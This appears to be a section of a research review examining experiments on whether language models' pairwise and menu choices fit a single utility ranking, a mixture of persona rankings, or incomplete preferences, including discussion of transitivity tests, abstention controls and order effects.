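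Even a model with incomplete preferences might fail to abstain. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could recognize gaps in the preferences described in a prompt. For example, suppose a person likes apples more than bananas, bananas more than cherries, and cherries more than dates. This ranking alone does not determine whether she would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry, since the first pair has both the best fruit and the worst.

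On nearly every such comparison, all four models tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B) favored the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. The models seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

The models made different mistakes when the prompt listed an incomplete set of comparisons between single items. To tell whether *a* is better than *b*, a model has to look for a chain of stated preferences from one to the other. Claude and Gemini often gave a definite answer when no chain existed, or rejected the input as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable even though a chain existed.

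Adding the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks. On incomplete lists of comparisons, it made Gemini better at noticing gaps but led Claude to choose that answer even when the comparisons settled the question. The models were reading someone else's preferences, so these results do not show how complete their own preferences are. They do show that offering the option to abstain can produce unwarranted abstentions as well as reveal real gaps, and that a lack of abstentions is weak evidence of a complete ranking.

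A model's report that it has no preference may not match its forced choices. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, models accurately reported that a user had no color preference, but the models' color choices still changed with the user's attitude to risk.

Several controls can make abstentions easier to interpret:

- Some questions should compare an option with itself, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, to check that the model distinguishes "equal" from "depends".
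- Others should have an obvious answer, such as A+ or A, to detect a model that abstains out of habit.
- Stating all the relevant facts reduces the chance that "depends" refers to missing information.
- Finally, the researcher can tell the model to play the Carer. If it abstained on A and B because its personas disagreed, it should now pick A. If it continues to abstain, the cause is probably something else.

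### What different results would mean

The table below assumes that the controls worked, that there is enough data to detect weak links, and that the model's forced answers vary between runs. "Linked" means that two answers from the same conversation are correlated. The dilution column refers to a pair that the model does not already answer 50–50.

| Joint answers | Named personas' ratings | Frequencies after dilution | Abstentions | Best explanation |
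|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Predict choices | Unchanged | Common on disputed pairs, even after an improvement | Personas whose disagreements leave the model undecided |
| Linked | Predict choices | Unchanged | Rare, or unrelated to disputes | One persona drawn at random for each conversation, with no sign of incomplete preferences |
| Linked | Predict choices | Closer to 50% | Any pattern | Personas that make more errors when less is at stake |
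| Linked | Do not predict choices | Unchanged | Any pattern | Several rankings, but not those of the named personas |
| Independent | Predict choices | Unchanged | Any pattern | A persona drawn afresh for each question |
| Independent | Do not predict choices | Unchanged | Fewer after an improvement | One ranking with a constant rate of slips; counts against personas |
| Independent | Do not predict choices | Closer to 50% | Fewer after an improvement | One utility function with random errors; the strongest result against personas |

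## What experiments on language models have found

If a language model has one complete ranking, a single utility function should predict its choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and fitted the separate-variance Thurstone model to the answers.

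### One utility function per model

For larger models, the fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately and cycles were rarer. For the largest models, sampled answers about three events formed a cycle less than 1 percent of the time. Answers chosen by coin toss would form a cycle 25 percent of the time, and a model that followed one ranking in 90 percent of its answers to each question would produce one 9 percent of the time.

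This still leaves room for disagreement within a model. Two personas that disagreed about *x* and *y* but both ranked *z* last would never produce a cycle among the three. The accuracy measure also doesn't reflect minority preferences, because it counts only the option that the model chose more often in each pair. If one persona had 70 percent of the weight and another had 30 percent, the first would determine the more frequent choice in every pair, and its utilities could predict all the results even if the second disagreed about everything.

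Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This does not rule out a model having several utility functions, because a weighted sum of expected-utility functions is also an expected-utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. They found that larger models chose the same option more consistently across different versions of a question, and interpreted this as emerging completeness. But the models had to choose in every case, and an agent that cannot compare two options may still always take the more familiar one. Decisiveness therefore can't show whether the models' preferences were complete.

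Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes answered "A" whichever event was listed first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, though it always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. They conclude that always answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference. They also found that counting such pairs as 50–50 made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

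The small-improvement test could show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between the two options at $3,000 or unable to compare them. If it were indifferent, it should take the money at $3,100. Changing the amount about threefold is too coarse to distinguish these cases.

Gilg and colleagues also found that a model's utilities depend on its persona prompt. When they had a model play American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

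### Several rankings per model

To test whether models draw on several coherent rankings, Chawla and colleagues gave seven open models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, four lists of 50 items:

- jokes (which is funnier?)
- people in the path of a runaway car (which one should be sacrificed?)
- American cities (which has more people?)
- radioactive isotopes (which has the longer half-life?)

Each list has 1,225 possible pairs. The models compared every pair under four prompts and in both orders, with random letters as labels. The researchers sampled several answers to each version of the question.

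The researchers first tested whether any single ranking could explain the answers. For each group of three items, they calculated how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and averaged these shortfalls. They then simulated a model with one noisy ranking, in which the probability of choosing one item over another depended only on the difference between the items' overall win rates. They used whichever increasing function of that difference fitted the data best, rather than assuming a particular formula such as Bradley-Terry.

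The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. For example, gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and option order to check whether either caused this. Every result was significant at the 5 percent level, but the effects varied in size. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, the average shortfall typically exceeded the simulated one by about 9 percentage points. For Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, the excess was only 0.02 points.

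Next, the researchers fitted their mixture model with at most five rankings. They report an effective number of rankings that accounts for their weights. For example, two equally weighted rankings count as 2, while two rankings with weights of 90 and 10 percent count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
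| gpt-oss-20b | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge reliably.

In 19 of the 28 cases, the fit used clearly more than one ranking. The two values of 4.9 are close to the limit of five, so a higher limit might have produced higher numbers. These two values are also among the least certain, because the method was less accurate on simulated data with five rankings than on simulated data with fewer.

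The researchers also applied the method to human answers to the same moral dilemmas, which came from many people and so gave good reason to expect a mixture. The fit divided the answers into three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The ranking with the largest weight places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The next places saving doctors and executives above saving children and pregnant women.

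Gemma 4 31B's single ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the largest human component. Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two components resembled either of the two main human ones. So if the components are personas, they are not always recognizable types of people.

A model with more rankings can fit the same data better just because it has more adjustable numbers. To control for this, Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their answers from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas.

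For cities and jokes, the gains were small or absent. The paper's counts do not support its explanation that the fits on those tasks were close to a single ranking. Four of the seven models had more than two effective rankings for cities, and five had more than 1.6 for jokes. Extra rankings that do little to improve predictions may partly reflect noise.

### What a component might be

City populations have correct answers, so differences between rankings of them cannot reflect different values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41 percent, ranked it third on the list of cities, while the largest component ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues treat such disagreement as confusion, distinct from the plurality of values they see in the moral dilemmas.

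A model could produce this pattern if its population estimates were fairly reliable for most cities but unreliable for Denver. Some runs would place Denver near the top and others near the bottom, while the rest of the ranking stayed much the same. A mixture of rankings can reproduce independent noise that is larger for one item, so the fitting method could find several components even if the model had no personas.

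The same explanation may apply to some of the moral results. The single-ranking simulation and the Bradley-Terry models used for comparison both give every item the same noise. The researchers did not fit the separate-variance model of Mazeika and colleagues to their data, so it is unclear how much of the mixture's advantage would remain if some items were noisier than others.

The cycle involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman is harder to explain this way. If the true probabilities form a cycle, no Thurstone model with independent normal errors can produce them, whatever its variances. But the main test doesn't show how common such cycles are, because it measures shortfalls from the strong condition, which can also occur without a cycle.

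The transitivity test and the mixture fit also disagree. The test found excess violations in all nine cases where the fit gave one ranking or very nearly one. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the typical excess was almost 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study, yet the effective number of rankings was 1.0. Either something other than a mixture of rankings causes at least some of these violations, or the fitting method missed some rankings.

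Another problem is that the fit combined the answers to all four prompts, two of which assigned a role, such as a professional comedian for the jokes. If a model ranked jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, the fit could find two rankings even if each prompt produced only one. One of the personas would then have come from the researchers' prompt. The researchers repeated the transitivity test for each prompt separately, but not the mixture fit, so combining the prompts may have inflated the numbers in the table.

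Finally, every comparison was a separate call to the model, so the data contain no joint answers that could reveal a persona.

### Moral choices that fit no mixture

Wasson and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any fixed mixture of rankings could produce a model's choice probabilities exactly. They took six one-sentence stories for each of seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and arranged the stories in six sets from most to least serious. One set included stories about a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats and a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike.

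Each model compared all 21 pairs in a set twice, with the two stories in reverse order the second time. The five models produced 60 choice sets in total. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each of three tests. A set fit one ranking if, in every pair, the model chose the higher-ranked story at least half the time. A stricter version of this test required at least 90 percent.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking at 90 percent | Mixture of rankings |
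|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The mixture test is more demanding than the one-ranking test, which may be partly why these results seem to favor a single ranking over a mixture. A model can pass the one-ranking test with any amount of random variation, as long as it never favors the lower-ranked story in a pair. It passes the mixture test only if all 21 probabilities match some weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings.

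Even a very consistent model can fail the mixture test. For example, it violates the triangle inequality if it picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* 99 percent of the time each, but *x* over *z* only 95 percent of the time. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90 percent test failed the mixture test.

First-token probabilities have no sampling error, so even a small deviation from a fixed mixture could cause a failure. The paper does not state the numerical tolerance it used. The 47 failures are evidence against a fixed mixture as an exact description of these choices, but they do not show how far the choices were from fitting one.

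The order of the stories had a much larger effect than such small deviations. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or how the answers failed to form one. In the fourth set, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts and canceling a blind date after seeing the woman as the second mildest. Reversing the order swapped the positions of these two acts.

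A preference for one position could cause such reversals. If the researchers had listed the seven acts in a fixed sequence, a model that always chose Situation 1 would produce a transitive ranking, and swapping the order within each pair would reverse it. A consistent ranking in one order therefore does not show that the model is responding to the acts themselves. A fixed mixture of personas with moral views should give the same probabilities in both orders.

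### How averaging can create order

Wasson and colleagues then averaged the 12 sets for each model. The averages for the four models other than Llama 4 fit both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, even though none of Gemini's 12 individual sets had fit a mixture. All four models now ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as mildest, as most people had in an earlier study.

According to the paper, the average rankings match none of the individual sets. This is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in the detailed results GPT-5.2 gave exactly its average ranking in both orders of the fourth set.

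For example, suppose that in one order a model chooses *x* over *y* with probability 0.9, *y* over *z* with probability 0.9, and *x* over *z* with probability 0.6. In the other order, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. No mixture of rankings can produce either set. But all three averages are 0.5, which an equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse would produce. Averaging can therefore hide a failure on this test. It can't create one if both orders pass, because the average of two mixtures is also a mixture.

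Averaging can also create disagreement when each set of probabilities fits a clear ranking. In an example from the paper, the probabilities of choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *x* over *z* are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fits the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*. In another set they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits *y*, *z*, *x*. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. If two prompts produced these two sets, a researcher who combined the answers might conclude that the model had several rankings under each prompt. The mixture fit of Chawla and colleagues carries this risk.

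### Gambles

In an earlier study, Song and colleagues found much better support for mixtures. They asked ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to choose between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $25.43 and an 8/24 chance of winning $24.16. They used five sets of five gambles and presented each set in six formats. They asked about each pair in both orders, with ten random seeds per order, to get 20 answers per pair.

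The data were also tested for substantial evidence against each account of the choices. They gave such evidence against a mixture of rankings in 10 of 300 tests, and against a single ranking under the weak condition in one of 300. All 11 failures came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Small changes in format seemed to matter, since six failures occurred when the prompt showed prizes with a dollar sign and probabilities as percentages.

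A mixture was usually the best-supported account for every model except Llama 3 70B Instruct. The results for base models consistently favored it, which fits the idea that base models are mixtures of many speakers and that post-training narrows the range of speakers.

But a model with no preferences would give a similar result. If it answered at random, with equal chances for each option, all its choice probabilities would be 0.5, which an equal mixture of all possible rankings also produces. These probabilities are well inside the range that mixtures allow, so moderate sampling error would not push them out. But they are at the edge of what a single ranking allows under the weak condition, so any sampling error could create an apparent cycle. The comparison would therefore tend to favor the mixture. A model that always chose the gamble presented first would look the same after the researchers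 combined the two orders.

### Menus of watches

Pairwise choices are only part of the evidence about a mixture, because a persona should also choose consistently from longer lists. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) developed faster methods for testing such choices and applied them to two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

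The models chose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, which differed in features such as size, color and price. The menus included every pair, every group of three and a sample of the larger groups. The researchers told each model that it was spending its own money and had to pick exactly one watch, without declaring a tie or giving an answer such as "it depends". They asked each model 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order.

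Neither GPT-6 Luna's choices nor DeepSeek's fit any mixture of rankings. The reported *p*-value was 0.000 for both models, based on 10,000 simulated samples. The distance between the observed choice probabilities and the closest mixture was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95 percent confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek (5.5 to 9.0).

These distances combine the errors from all 8,807 menus. The total for GPT-6 Luna is what it would be if the closest mixture shifted about 10 percentage points of probability from one watch to another in every menu, and the total for DeepSeek corresponds to a shift of about 5 points. These deviations are too large to dismiss as a product of the sample's size, but a mixture might still describe many of the choices approximately.

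DeepSeek's smaller distance may reflect more random choices rather than more coherent preferences. Both models answered the same number of questions, so DeepSeek's wider confidence interval suggests that its choices were more random. Adding randomness to a model's choices generally brings them closer to a mixture, and a model that chose completely at random from every menu would fit one perfectly.

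In a fixed mixture, adding an option to the menu can never make another option more likely to be chosen. A model could break this rule on longer menus, for example if adding a watch made one of the others look like a bargain, even if its choices between pairs fit a mixture. The menus might also change the weights, for example if a long list of expensive watches made a wealthy persona more likely. The experiment is evidence against personas with both fixed weights and complete rankings, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

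### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what they compared, how they combined the answers, and what counted as success.

| Study | Options | Answers | Combined before the main test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 events, in pairs | Usually 10 samples per question | Both orders | One utility function predicts large models' choices well |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 items per task, in pairs | Repeated samples | Four prompts and both orders | Several rankings often predict better than one |
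| Wasson and colleagues | 7 moral violations, in pairs | First-token probabilities | Nothing | 36 of 60 sets fit one ranking and 13 fit a mixture |
| Song and colleagues | 5 gambles, in pairs | 20 samples per pair | Both orders and ten seeds | Evidence against a mixture in 10 of 300 tests |
| Chang and colleagues | 18 watches, in menus | 2,000 samples per menu | Random orders | No mixture fits either model |

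The results appear to conflict partly because the studies tested different things. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicted better than a single noisy ranking, but they did not test whether any mixture could reproduce the probabilities exactly. A mixture can therefore be the better of two approximations and still fail the exact tests that Wasson and colleagues and Chang and colleagues used. Similarly, a single utility function can predict which option a model usually picks without explaining how often the model picks each one.

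With 20 answers per pair, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a violation as large as the one found for the watches could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 answers the standard error is about 1 point, and with first-token probabilities it is zero. This difference in precision may help explain why mixtures fit so well for the Llama models and so badly in the moral comparisons. The number of options also differed, and the conditions for a mixture become harder to satisfy as options are added.

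Combining different orders probably also contributed. In the moral comparisons, it helped turn frequent failures into successes for four of the five models. The tests with gambles combined the orders from the start, so position effects that canceled out would not have counted against a mixture. Randomizing the order for the watches should have had a similar effect, but the mixture still failed, so position effects that cancel out cannot fully explain that failure.

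The number of rankings needed to represent a model's choices depends on the subject and the model, even when the method stays the same. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B's choices required more rankings for jokes than for moral dilemmas, while Qwen 3.6 35B's required more for moral dilemmas. A finding about one model's moral choices is therefore a poor guide to another model's choices, or to the same model's choices on another subject.

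Reasoning might also affect the results. A model that reasons before it answers can base its answer on one consideration, or one false memory, and may base it on a different one in another run. First-token probabilities don't capture this variation. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make moral choices more transitive.

The existing results allow one rough comparison between a model that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. Chawla and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model derived from a Qwen model of the same size, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers without a reasoning trace. The two had similar numbers of rankings for half-lives (4.1 and 4.5), jokes (1.6 and 1.9) and cities (3.0 for both). For moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 had 4.9 and Qwen had 2.8. Two of these eight fits did not converge reliably, including Qwen's for moral dilemmas, and the models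 differ in more than their use of reasoning. A cleaner experiment would test one model on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off, and analyze each prompt and order separately.
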